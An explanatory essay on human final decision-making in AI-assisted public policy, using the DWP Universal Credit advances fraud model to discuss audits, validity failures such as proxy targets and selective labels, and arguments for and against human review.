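# Human final decisions in AI-assisted public policy, and why checking the data and the algorithm is not enough

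## How a model enters a public decision, and what is usually checked

In AI-assisted public decision-making, a government agency uses a computer model to score, rank, calculate, summarise or draft, while an official keeps the legal authority to decide. That official is the final decision-maker and answers for the result. The model output is whatever the system produces for the official, such as a score, a flag, a sum of money, a recommendation or a text.

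An OECD report on AI in social security finds that agencies running social programmes in the organisation's mostly rich member countries use AI largely to support clients, speed up back-office work and look for fraud. Some uses are routine, such as at Finland's social insurance institution, Kela, which uses AI to sort the millions of documents that people attach to their claims each year. A platform in Catalonia goes further and works out who is eligible for help with energy costs, the report says.

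Front-line officials have always had to apply the same rules to everybody while also responding to each person's circumstances. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that this tension explains why governments want models, for accuracy and consistency, and then require a human at the end, for judgment. He collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, by which he means a person's judgment when a model makes a particular prediction. He argues that their common weakness is assuming that people can do this job. Whether they can depends a good deal on where in the process the model is used and what the official sees.

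### A claim for Universal Credit

Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age in Britain. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays it in arrears after a monthly assessment of earnings, and new claimants wait five weeks for their first payment. The Institute for Government (2026) lists both among the features that draw criticism.

A fixed rule sets the amount of the award. Some claimants have a "work allowance", an amount they can earn before their payments start to fall, according to *Gov Tracker* (2026), a log of government promises kept by the fact-checking charity Full Fact. A computer calculates the award but predicts nothing. The same inputs always give the same award, so a mistake must come from the wording of the rule, the program that carries it out, or wrong figures.

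A claimant who cannot cover her bills during the five-week wait for her first payment may ask for an advance of up to the whole of the estimated amount. The department granted 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of the tool used on these requests, describes a different sort of model, a classifier. It learns from past requests which features of a claim tend to go with fraud, then gives each new request a probability of being fraudulent. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, requests that score above a threshold go to an employee for review. The employee looks at all the available information and approves or declines the request. Requests that no fraud control picks out are typically paid the same day.

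The department does not show the employee the model's score or reveal that the model sent the request. It also mixes in control cases, so that the employee can infer less from being sent a file. If the employee turns down a request, the claimant can ask again, and the underlying claim for Universal Credit continues separately. Before the department used the model and its other data checks, every claimant had to attend an appointment in person to receive an advance. The department withholds the training data, the model's architecture and the number of requests the model handles.

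A claim can still be checked after payments begin. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported in 2026 that the department was testing a machine-learning model to help choose claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. As with advances, the model selects claims for staff to decide on. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October, the department denied using AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. This denial is consistent with the Advances model only because that model refers claims to staff deciding on a payment, not to investigators.

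Recommendations and generated summaries do not appear in the published account of advances, though officials encounter both elsewhere. A recommendation is a proposed decision, such as a pretrial risk tool's advice that a judge release a defendant. A generated summary is a short version of a long file, written by a language model, which is a program that produces text. An official may read only the summary, so what the program includes affects which facts she knows.

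### Part of the decision, or a check on it

People use "human in the loop" to mean nearly anything. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test of whether the process would produce any decision if the person did nothing. If it would not, she is part of the decision, like a gate that someone has to open. If the decision would go through by default and she can only stop or change it, she corrects it, and they compare her to a switch. The two roles can look almost alike on a screen, but in the first the system waits for the official's approval before acting, while in the second it gives her a limited time to object and then acts anyway.

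An official who must click "approve" on every case is part of every decision, even if she reads none of the cases. Baum and Laux do not count such rubber-stamping as oversight, a word they reserve for someone with the preparation and the position to notice problems and intervene.

Timing also matters for people in the correcting role. A supervisor who watches cases live can still change the outcome for the person concerned. A reviewer who reads the logs at the end of the month can only improve decisions in later cases, unless the agency delays its decisions until the review is over. Someone who sets limits in advance, such as the score above which a request must go to a person, shapes decisions that she will never see.

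In the advances process, an employee decides only the requests that reach her. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, the ultimate safeguard is that "there is always a human intervention and decision". But the same assessment uses requests that the system approves automatically as a comparison for waiting times. Human review therefore protects against wrongful refusals but hardly against wrongful payments. Analysts later study the results and retrain the model, and any corrections they make benefit later claimants.

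Sometimes the same official decides the case and monitors the system. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem, because an official engaged in running a process can lose the distance she needs to criticise it.

### Four outcomes and a few terms

A flag on a request can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one.

| | The request is fraudulent | The request is honest |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags it | True positive: an employee can stop the payment | False positive: the claimant waits, and an employee may wrongly refuse |
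| The model does not flag it | False negative: the money goes out | True negative: the claimant gets the money, usually the same day |

A false positive is a person whom the model wrongly flags, and a false negative is a case that it wrongly fails to flag. The effect of a false positive depends on what happens after the flag. If the model flags an applicant for an advance and the employee approves the application, the applicant waits a median of one day longer. Another of the department's models flags child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. In *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, reports the department's estimate that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears. A false positive from that model means some wasted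 help.

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing a model looks for is present. When it is low, even a good model can flag many honest people, because there are so many more of them. Official figures on benefits give only a rough idea of this rate, because they are shares of money rather than of cases. The written answer in UK Parliament put benefit fraud at 2.2%, and NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) put overpayments at 3.3% of all benefit spending and 9.7% for Universal Credit.

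In a letter to MPs, the head of DWP admitted that the department runs no random enquiry programme to measure how many requests for advances are fraudulent, and instead infers the level from its wider statistics. Its estimate for 2024–25 is between £0 and £60 million, or up to about 7.5% of the money advanced.

An override is a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation, such as when a judge detains a defendant whom the tool recommended releasing. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. Hiding the score from the employee removes advice she might follow, but it does not help her catch requests the model failed to flag, because she seldom sees them apart from the control cases.

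### What auditors look at

A usual audit covers the quality of the training data, the code, the model's accuracy and its group fairness, meaning whether it treats some groups worse than others. A thorough audit covers much more. For example, *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) lists 56 criteria, drawn from the research literature and a panel of experts in law, public policy and technology, and arranges them in a grid. The rows are data, model, code and system. The columns are development (records of how people made and documented each item), assessment (tests of its qualities), mitigation (remedies for the faults that tests reveal) and assurance (guarantees about its use). Auditors grade each criterion, and the finished scorecard is the system card.

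Of the 56 criteria, 39 concern data, model or code. They include the accuracy of the labels (the recorded answers from which a model learns), tests with inputs designed to fool the model, and code review by someone who did not write the code. The other 17 concern the system in its setting, including training for operators, monitoring of accuracy in live use, a channel for feedback, remedies for people whom the system harms, and human oversight.

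A system in which no person can intervene fails the oversight criterion, whatever its purpose. But auditors grade that criterion on whether suitable policies and mechanisms exist, so an agency could pass even if its staff never catch a mistake. No criterion requires the auditor to review a finished decision and check whether it was right. Gursoy and Kakadiaris add that their benchmark suits models that learn from labelled examples and fits rule-based systems poorly, so the formula that sets a Universal Credit award would largely fall outside it.

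DWP's fairness assessment applied the accuracy and fairness tests to a live system. For accuracy, analysts found that staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among requests that the model rated high-risk as in a random control sample. The ratio alone doesn't show how often staff confirmed fraud, since 29% against 10% gives the same ratio as 2.9% against 1%. The absolute effect seems small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported that over three years staff had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model rated high-risk, which saved less than £5 million.

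To check fairness, the analysts divided each group's rate by a comparison group's rate and treated any result outside 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred as UK nationals, and their referrals were about as likely (0.97 times) to end in refusal. Relative to their numbers, more than twice as many non-UK nationals as UK nationals therefore had to wait for a request that an employee then approved.

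Age was the only legally protected characteristic the analysts could test, because too few of the referred claimants had answered the department's optional equality questions. DWP concluded there were minimal concerns of discrimination and decided to retrain the model.

The IMA (2026), an outside body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, checked the model's inputs on a visit to the department and came away assured that nationality is not a risk factor. This is consistent with the model picking out foreigners more often, because other inputs can be correlated with nationality.

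The department's assessment calculates all its outcome figures as if the employee's decision were correct. A referral counts as correct if the employee refused payment. If she refused an honest applicant, the audit records a success for the model, and the refusal may end up among the past outcomes used to train the next version. The department also sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests, which is a real safeguard against missed fraud, but it judges those results by staff decisions too.

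To find out whether a decision was right, somebody has to test it against something else. They can check whether the regulations allow the employee's ground for refusal, and whether the documents in the claimant's file support it. They can also use independent evidence, which neither the model nor the employee produced. A random enquiry, in which investigators fully examine a sample of requests whatever their score, would provide such evidence, but the department does not run one for advances.

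An agency can also check what happened after its decisions. Claimants can appeal, and the agency can count how often they win. Refused advances allow another check, because the applicant's claim for Universal Credit continues. If many of the applicants behind those 7,000 refusals later proved their entitlement, the refusals would look doubtful. The department could count these applicants without examining the model.

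## Why sound data and a sound model can still produce a wrong decision

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are past cases set aside before training, and count how often its output matches the answer in the record. A good result shows that the model reproduces the record for people like those already in it. The test doesn't establish whether the person now applying should get the money, so an agency can get that decision wrong even with clean data and a model that passes.

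Social scientists discuss this gap as a question of validity. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) calls a predictive algorithm valid "when it predicts the quantity that we think it does". The paper puts validity before fairness because it is hard to judge whether a model treats people fairly without knowing what it predicts.

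### A target that stands in for another

Agencies can rarely record the outcome they care about. No database lists everyone who has committed a crime, so designers of risk tools for American courts use arrests as a proxy target, a measurable outcome that a model predicts in place of the one the agency cares about. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, which counts any new arrest within two years as reoffending. This definition includes people who were wrongly arrested and misses people whose new crimes the police never solve.

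Arrests for violent crime are often considered the safest proxy for offending, because police have less discretion over them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states. In Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults in Memphis led to an arrest, against 54% in and around Nashville. Across the sample, police arrested 56% of white offenders and 42% of Black offenders, largely because forces in areas with more Black offenders made arrests less often. Earlier research found that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, so no single correction would work for every crime. Some of the variation between places may arise because certain forces don't report incidents that end without an arrest.

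Fraud is hard to record because it depends on intent. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), DWP used inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy for fraud, which does not distinguish a claimant who misreads a form from one who lies on it. If the labels come from past investigations, the model's predictions also reflect whom investigators chose to look at.

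Held-out data cannot expose a bad proxy, because its labels are the same proxy, such as arrests or inaccuracies. Jacobs and Wallach point out that comparing the model with another tool helps little if that tool also uses arrests. It helps more to check the model against an outcome that its designers did not use. Jacobs and Wallach cite work by Obermeyer and colleagues on a model that chose American patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Obermeyer and colleagues looked at patients' health and found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. Black patients had cost the system less than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care.

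Coston proposes a statistical test for one version of the problem, in which a model predicts something it should not, such as race. The analyst names a permissible outcome and an impermissible one, rescales the model's score separately to fit each, and measures its error for each person. The model passes only if it does reliably worse on the impermissible outcome. A model that Coston trained to predict law students' first-year grades failed the test for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. However, 93% of the students were white, so even a score with no information would, after rescaling, predict "white" every time and do about as well.

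The AUC is more informative here. It is the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The law-school model's AUC was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades. Coston could not establish that the COMPAS score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts whether a defendant is under 25. Under the test, such a result is inconclusive, and even passing would not show that re-arrest is a good measure of crime.

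An agency can also accurately predict an outcome that is the wrong one for its decision. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design*, describe child-welfare workers who must judge whether a child is in immediate danger, while their tool predicts whether the child will be living away from home in the long term. They argue that deciding whether such a tool is valid also requires settling policy questions, because the meaning of "risk" depends on legal definitions and on what staff must do with the score. They propose that developers, lawyers and front-line staff discuss these questions before anyone builds the tool. Their short position paper offers no evidence that this approach works, though discussion would probably reveal this particular mismatch early.

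### Outcomes nobody saw

A court finds out whether a defendant would miss his hearing only if the judge releases him. Statisticians call the missing outcomes for jailed defendants selective labels. The same problem arises in child protection, where the agency sees whether a child is later removed from home only if staff chose to investigate the report.

Suppose two defendants have the same record and therefore the same risk score, but the judge releases only the one whose employer came to court to vouch for him. Of the people she releases for this reason, 10% miss their hearings. Of the people she detains, 40% might have missed theirs if released, but nobody can observe this. A model trained on these cases will estimate a 10% risk for everyone with that record. Testing it on held-out data won't reveal the error, because those cases also come only from people whom judges released.

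The gap can also hide unfairness. Coston and colleagues cite Kallus and Zhou's analysis of New York City stop-and-search records, in which error rates looked equal among people the police had stopped but were unequal among all residents.

Past decisions can also change the outcomes that do get recorded. If investigators visited a family and arranged help, the child may have come to no harm, and a model trained on such cases will rate similar families as low risk. It will then recommend that the hotline drop calls about families whom a visit would help.

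Analysts can sometimes estimate what would have happened to people if the decision had been different, provided the agency recorded everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Otherwise, they need something that influenced the decision but had no other effect on the outcome, such as the random assignment of judges. Without either, they can only calculate a range of possible answers, unless the agency is willing to decide a few cases at random.

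### Cases unlike the old ones

Many agencies lack the data or staff to build a model and buy one instead, so its developers probably tested it on people other than those the agency serves. A well-known failure of this kind is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection and had a reported AUC of over 0.80. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers validated it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), an earlier working paper by much the same group, reports that it also raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. The AUC and the share of cases missed are not directly comparable, because the AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, while the share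 missed also depends on the score at which the hospital sets the alert. A hospital that bought the model because of its AUC therefore could not tell from that figure how many cases it would miss.

A model can also go out of date in the place where its developers built it. Coston and colleagues imagine a state that starts to require teachers and sports coaches to report suspected child abuse. The hotline then receives more calls, including some of a kind missing from the old records. Improvements can also make a model outdated. If a court starts sending defendants reminders of their hearings, a model trained on earlier years will overstate the risk that they fail to appear. Raji and colleagues call these predictions "zombie predictions".

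Testing on held-out data from an earlier period or another hospital will not reveal these problems. An agency has to test the model on its own recent cases and keep doing so. Even then, the model may fail in live use, as Amsterdam's welfare model Smart Check did after passing its tests.

### When the problem is rare

The share of bad cases (the base rate) can change from one setting to another, which changes how likely a flagged case is to be bad, even if the model works as well as ever. For example, a hypothetical model might flag 80% of the bad cases (80% sensitivity) and leave 80% of the good ones unflagged (80% specificity).

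| Step | Half of all cases are bad | 5% of cases are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases flagged (base rate × sensitivity) | 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 |
| Good cases flagged (share of good cases × the 20% wrongly flagged) | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| All cases flagged | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.04 + 0.19 = 0.23 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.40 / 0.50 = 80% | 0.04 / 0.23 = about 17% |

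At the lower rate of 5%, 50 of every thousand claims are bad, and the model flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 honest claims, so 83% of the 230 flagged files an employee opens will be honest claims. The model's accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because it classifies 80% of all claims correctly at both rates. For 80% of flags to be right at the lower rate, with the same sensitivity, the model could wrongly flag only about 1% of honest claims instead of 20%.

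Held-out data would show how many flags are right if they were a random sample of live claims. Often they are not, because developers add bad cases to give the model enough to learn from, or because the labelled cases come from past investigations of claims that already looked suspicious. An agency can check this by independently investigating live flags and counting how many were right. To estimate in advance how likely a flag is to be right, it also needs the base rate of bad claims, which DWP does not measure for advances.

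### What the file leaves out

Suppose 30% of claimants with a new address, a new bank account and no recent earnings are committing fraud, and the model gives one such claimant a score of 30%. The score is correct for the group, and testing on held-out data will confirm it. But this claimant moved because she fled a violent partner, and the data do not include a letter from the refuge that explains everything that looks odd in her record.

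At child-protection hotlines, the official and the model can each lack information the other has. The call worker hears what the caller alleges, while the model uses administrative records that the worker seldom has time to read in full. Coston and colleagues give this as a reason to use a model, since the records may contain a pattern of risk that the caller did not mention. But the model lacks what the caller said, which is an equally good reason to have someone who heard the call make the decision.

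An official can check for missing facts by reading the file, asking the person about anything suspicious, and giving reasons the person can answer. This is simple but slow. Missing facts also make selective labels harder to correct, because a judge who releases a man after hearing from his employer may leave no record of why. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses causal diagrams to work out how problems such as measurement error, unobserved facts, selection bias and the effects of past interventions interact.

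### A rule written wrongly into code

The formula that sets a Universal Credit award uses no proxy target or training data, but it can still misstate a person's income. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a case that Human Rights Watch reported, in which the system counted a claimant's earnings over a one-month window that began when she claimed. If a claimant was paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both paydays could fall in the same window, and the system would treat her monthly wage as £2,000.

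This matters even if her next window contains no payday and her award goes back up. Suppose, for illustration, that her work allowance is £400 a month. With one payday in each window, £600 of her pay counts against her award each time, or £1,200 over two months. With both paydays in one window, £1,600 counts in that month and the next month's allowance goes unused.

Jacobs and Wallach treat this as a measurement error and do not discuss whether it was lawful. But the same sort of code could break the law. If a statute entitles people to support based on their monthly earnings, a program that counts whatever income arrives within a set period applies a different rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged people's yearly income over shorter periods, is a notorious example.

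Comparing the code with its specification would not reveal this fault, because the two match. Testing against past awards would not reveal it either, because the same program produced them. Jacobs and Wallach suggest starting the window on different dates to see whether the measured income changes, which would have caught the fault. To find legal mistakes in general, a lawyer has to work out a sample of awards from the statute and the payslips, without using the program.

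### Who is at risk and who would benefit

In an example that Raji and colleagues borrow, a forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, because everybody knows what an umbrella does. The effects of most social programmes are less predictable. Many places in the United States rank homeless people with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which assesses how likely someone is to return to homelessness within two years without more housing support. In the notation of causal inference, this is E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help for a person with characteristics X. The benefit of help is the difference between that and E[Y(1) | X], the expected outcome with help.

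Suppose two people apply for one available flat. The first has a 70% chance of becoming homeless again without the flat and a 65% chance with it. The second has a 40% chance without it and a 10% chance with it. Even if a model predicts both applicants' risk without the flat correctly, ranking them by that risk gives the flat to the first applicant. This lowers that person's chance of homelessness by 5 points, while giving the flat to the second would lower theirs by 30.

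Housing the first applicant may still be right. Many people think help should go to the worst-off, and risk is easier to estimate than benefit. Raji and colleagues want the agency to make that choice openly instead of accepting the one built into a tool.

Held-out data records only the outcome that followed whatever help each person got, so it cannot directly show what help would have changed. Finding out requires comparing people who received help with similar people who did not, ideally in a randomised trial. Such studies have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation by 7 percentage points in a six-year trial, while an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts found weak effects or none. The programmes and study methods differed, so comparing these results cannot isolate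 the value of the prediction. Even a model that estimates benefit may change nothing. In an earlier pilot, caseworkers could see which job programme a tool predicted would help each jobseeker most, and they largely ignored it.

### Values in the settings

Somebody has to choose the score above which a claim goes to an investigator. Suppose an agency thinks that paying a fraudulent claim is four times as bad as delaying an honest one. If p is the probability that a claim is fraudulent, the agency should flag the claim when 4 × p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 20%. If it thinks the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A held-out test can measure the errors at either threshold, but the choice between them depends on how much an honest claimant's wait matters, and a statistician has no special authority on that.

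The same goes for the choice of a fairness measure. If the two columns of the base-rate table represent two groups scored by one model, the model has the same error rates in both groups, yet a flag is right 80% of the time in one and 17% in the other. The dispute over COMPAS was roughly about this problem. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as risky more often than white defendants, and ProPublica's critics answered that a given score meant the same for both groups. Fogliato and colleagues note that later work proved a tool cannot satisfy both standards when the groups' rates of reoffending differ.

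Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should treat such disputes as disputes about values, because putting them in mathematical terms shuts out those whom the system affects most. The check is to publish the threshold and the fairness measure with reasons, and to have somebody who answers to the public for the policy approve them.

### Matching the failures to checks

| Failure | Why a held-out test misses it | Check that would reveal it |
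|---|---|---|
| Proxy target | The test answers are the same proxy | Compare scores with an outcome from outside the model, such as health records |
| Selective labels | Only people whose outcomes the agency saw are in the test | Estimate the unseen outcomes, or decide a few cases by lot |
| Population shift | The cases come from another time or place | Test on recent local cases, repeatedly |
| Low base rate | The test set may contain too many bad cases | Independently investigate live flags and count how many are right |
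| Missing facts | The same facts are missing from the test | Read the file and ask the person |
| Wrongly coded rule | Past answers come from the same program | Have a lawyer recalculate a sample by hand |
| Prediction without benefit | Each person has only one recorded outcome | Compare people with and without the help |
| Hidden choice of values | The test counts errors but cannot weigh them | Publish the settings and have an accountable person approve them |

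A defender of model testing can reply that most of these problems call for better data and better tests. That is true of the base rate, since a random sample of live cases shows how often a flag is correct. It is also mostly true of population shift, although an agency has to wait for outcomes and the population can change again. For selective labels, statistical corrections work if their assumptions hold, but an agency often cannot tell whether they do.

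Checking a proxy against other records is at best a partial remedy for bad proxies. In the United States, researchers compared scores from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child-welfare model that predicts removal from home, with hospital records. Children with higher scores also had a higher risk of emergency visits or hospital stays for injuries. This is good evidence that removal is related to harm, though the check would miss neglect that never sends a child to hospital. For unsolved crimes, there may be no second record to check against.

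Better data can also help show who benefits from help, but the agency has to create those data by helping some people and not others. It can add a column for common facts that the model lacks, but some cases will always involve relevant facts that no column records, such as those in a letter from a refuge. More data cannot correct a misreading of a statute or determine how long an honest claimant should wait.

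An official reviewing a single file also cannot detect several of these failures. She can find a missing fact, and perhaps a sum that does not match the payslips, but she cannot tell from one case that only 5% of claims are bad, or that the data leave out the people whom judges kept in jail.

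## Arguments for and against giving a person the final say

An official who reads the file can find the letter from the refuge, but that alone does not show that she should have the final say in every case. People argued about how much officials should be allowed to decide long before agencies had models. The political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about "street-level bureaucrats", the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who apply public policy to particular people. Green recounts that Lipsky called their duty to treat everybody alike while also responding to each person's circumstances an "essential paradox", because an official cannot do more of one without doing less of the other.

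The dispute over whether a person or a model should make the final decision largely repeats an older one over whether officials should follow rules or use their own judgment, with the model in place of the rules. Rules make decisions predictable and leave less room for an official's prejudices. But legislators often set vague or conflicting goals, so no rule fits every case.

### The case for a person

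Many arguments for human judgment assume that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. A predictive model fails this standard however accurate it is, because it works by generalising from earlier cases.

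Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, sees the same conflict in courtrooms. The law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the individual, while the authority of predictive algorithms comes from patterns in a population. Geddes argues that judges' growing use of these algorithms is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, add an argument from empathy. They imagine a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that he has a learning disability or looks after his siblings at home. She can give him more time or a different kind of assessment, whereas a system that applies one fixed standard to everybody would mark him down.

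But people generalise too. A caseworker who thinks she has seen this kind of claim before is comparing it with earlier cases, perhaps only the dozen she remembers, while a model draws on thousands. Binns's argument is about what human judgment can do, but an official with a few minutes per file may not do it. Individual justice can also conflict with equal treatment, since two officials who each consider the merits carefully may decide the same facts differently.

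Supporters of human decisions also argue that officials owe people reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan for unemployment appeals in Nevada that aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Under the plan, a tool analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends that the state approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and, if she agrees, signs and issues the decision. If she disagrees, she revises the document and the department investigates the discrepancy.

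A claimant would therefore receive a ruling signed by a person, but a program would have supplied the reasons. The referee might have reached the same conclusion for the same reasons, but five minutes is hardly enough time to find out. The plan also makes it easier for the referee to agree with the tool than to disagree. Investigating disagreements could help the department find faults in the tool, but a referee with a queue of appeals has a reason to avoid disagreeing.

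Somebody must also answer for the result. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the law holds people liable partly so that they compensate victims and partly so that the prospect of consequences deters them, and that so far only people can compensate victims or be deterred. If a doctor confirms an AI system's wrong diagnosis, the patient has someone to hold responsible. This shows that some person must answer for the result, but not that it should be the official who reviewed the file. It could instead be a minister or the head of the agency.

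Governments have accepted these arguments, at least formally. According to *The right to human decision*, political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population, including the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States, have endorsed a right to have a person review important AI decisions and make the final decision.

### The case for the model

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines the possible justifications for such a right and finds that none supports it in general. He considers decisions that a government makes in large numbers and for which it has enough past data to make useful predictions, such as those on welfare and bail. This scope excludes many of the questions that courts settle at trial.

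Huq's first argument is about accuracy. American courts interpret the constitutional guarantee of due process as requiring a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases, not a correct decision in every case. By that standard, an agency should prefer a more accurate model even though it will make mistakes in some cases, and Huq thinks that models often produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than officials do.

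One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city returned to human choices under community pressure and found far fewer. But pipes suit a model unusually well, because workers can check its prediction by digging up the pipe, and a defective pipe is exactly what the city is looking for. Agencies that look for fraud or child neglect have neither advantage.

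One compromise is to keep the model and have a person correct its errors. Huq discusses a case described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious official looked into the result. Huq finds the case troubling but warns against drawing a general rule from it, because a reviewer who corrects some of a model's errors will also override some of its correct outputs.

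The trade-off is simple to write down. Let e be the share of cases that the model gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and d the share of the model's correct outputs that she wrongly changes. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × d

Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she adds. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and the reviewer corrects 30 of those errors. If she also wrongly changes 5% of the 900 correct outputs, she adds 45 errors, and the agency ends up with 115 wrong decisions instead of 100.

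This sum treats all errors as equally bad. If the 30 corrections all restored housing to people like Taylor, and the 45 new errors all gave help to people who did not quite qualify, an agency could reasonably prefer the 115 errors.

Huq's evidence on added discretion comes from American sentencing. Federal judges once had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Crystal Yang, whose study Huq cites, found that a defendant could receive a sentence six months longer just by coming before a harsh judge. Larger differences do not prove that sentences became worse on average, because judges may have begun to weigh facts that the guidelines left out. Huq doubts that this explains much, and even if it did, it would be hard to justify giving a defendant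 a longer sentence because of which judge heard the case.

He also questions whether a human decision is more dignified. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may rank a person in minutes, discuss her failings in front of others and take a dislike to her. A machine's impersonal decision may be easier to bear. He does not think people are clearly better at giving reasons either, because a defendant without legal training may find the criminal courts as baffling as an algorithm.

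Huq would not let machines make decisions that call for moral judgment, or decisions where nothing measurable tracks what the agency cares about. For other decisions, he would give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with protection for due process, privacy and equality.

This case depends on the model being more accurate about the outcome that matters. A model that predicts arrests better than judges do may not predict crime better. Solove and Matsumi (2023) also argue, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, that deep flaws in human decisions do not mean machines will decide better. In their view, decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which error rates do not measure.

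### What citizens accept

Huq suspects that the demand for a human reviewer may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that today's children may grow up to find machine decisions ordinary. According to *A Right to a Better Decision*, The Regulatory Review's commentary on his article, the public may eventually call for AI to make government decisions.

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested attitudes with an online experiment in April 2019. They recruited unpaid volunteers from a German survey panel and kept 572 after removing 40 who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each participant read about 250 words on how the European Union sets its annual budget of €160 billion, with the same chart of the spending. The closing paragraph varied at random between three groups. One group read that politicians decide, as they do now.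 Another read about a possible process in which an AI system decides alone, and the third about one in which the system proposes a budget and politicians pass it.

Participants then rated the process on five-point scales. The first three rows of the table show estimated differences in score from the group that read about politicians alone. The last row shows average ratings from 1 to 5.

| What participants rated | Politicians alone | AI system alone | System proposes, politicians pass |
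|---|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens have a say | 0 | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Whether the process is fair and appropriate | 0 | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| Whether they accept the decision | 0 | −0.35 | +0.03 |
| Whether the budget will reach its goals | 3.37 | 3.15 | 3.29 |

The system alone scored significantly below the politicians on every measure, even though participants saw the same budget. Starke and Lünich had expected people to trust the system more to get results. When politicians had to pass the system's proposal, participants still thought citizens had less of a say, but the other three ratings did not differ significantly from those for politicians alone. The effects were small. Even the current process averaged only 1.90 out of 5 for giving citizens a say.

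The sample was not representative, since about 59% of participants had been through higher education. All the data came from Germany, and attitudes vary between countries. In a 2019 poll that Starke and Lünich cite, 43% of people in the Netherlands but only 19% in Portugal supported AI in policy-making. The experiment also concerned a hypothetical budget, and people waiting for a decision on their own benefit claims might feel differently. Participants did not learn whether the politicians would examine the proposal or approve it without checking. Their ratings show that participants liked having a politician involved, but not that they had reason to trust the politician to catch a bad proposal.

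### Human review as false comfort

Green worries about this kind of trust. He argues that when critics point out real problems with a tool, such as errors or bias, the government responds by promising that a person will make the final decision. The promise makes the tool acceptable, but the person cannot reliably correct it, so the agency keeps using a flawed tool that now gets less scrutiny.

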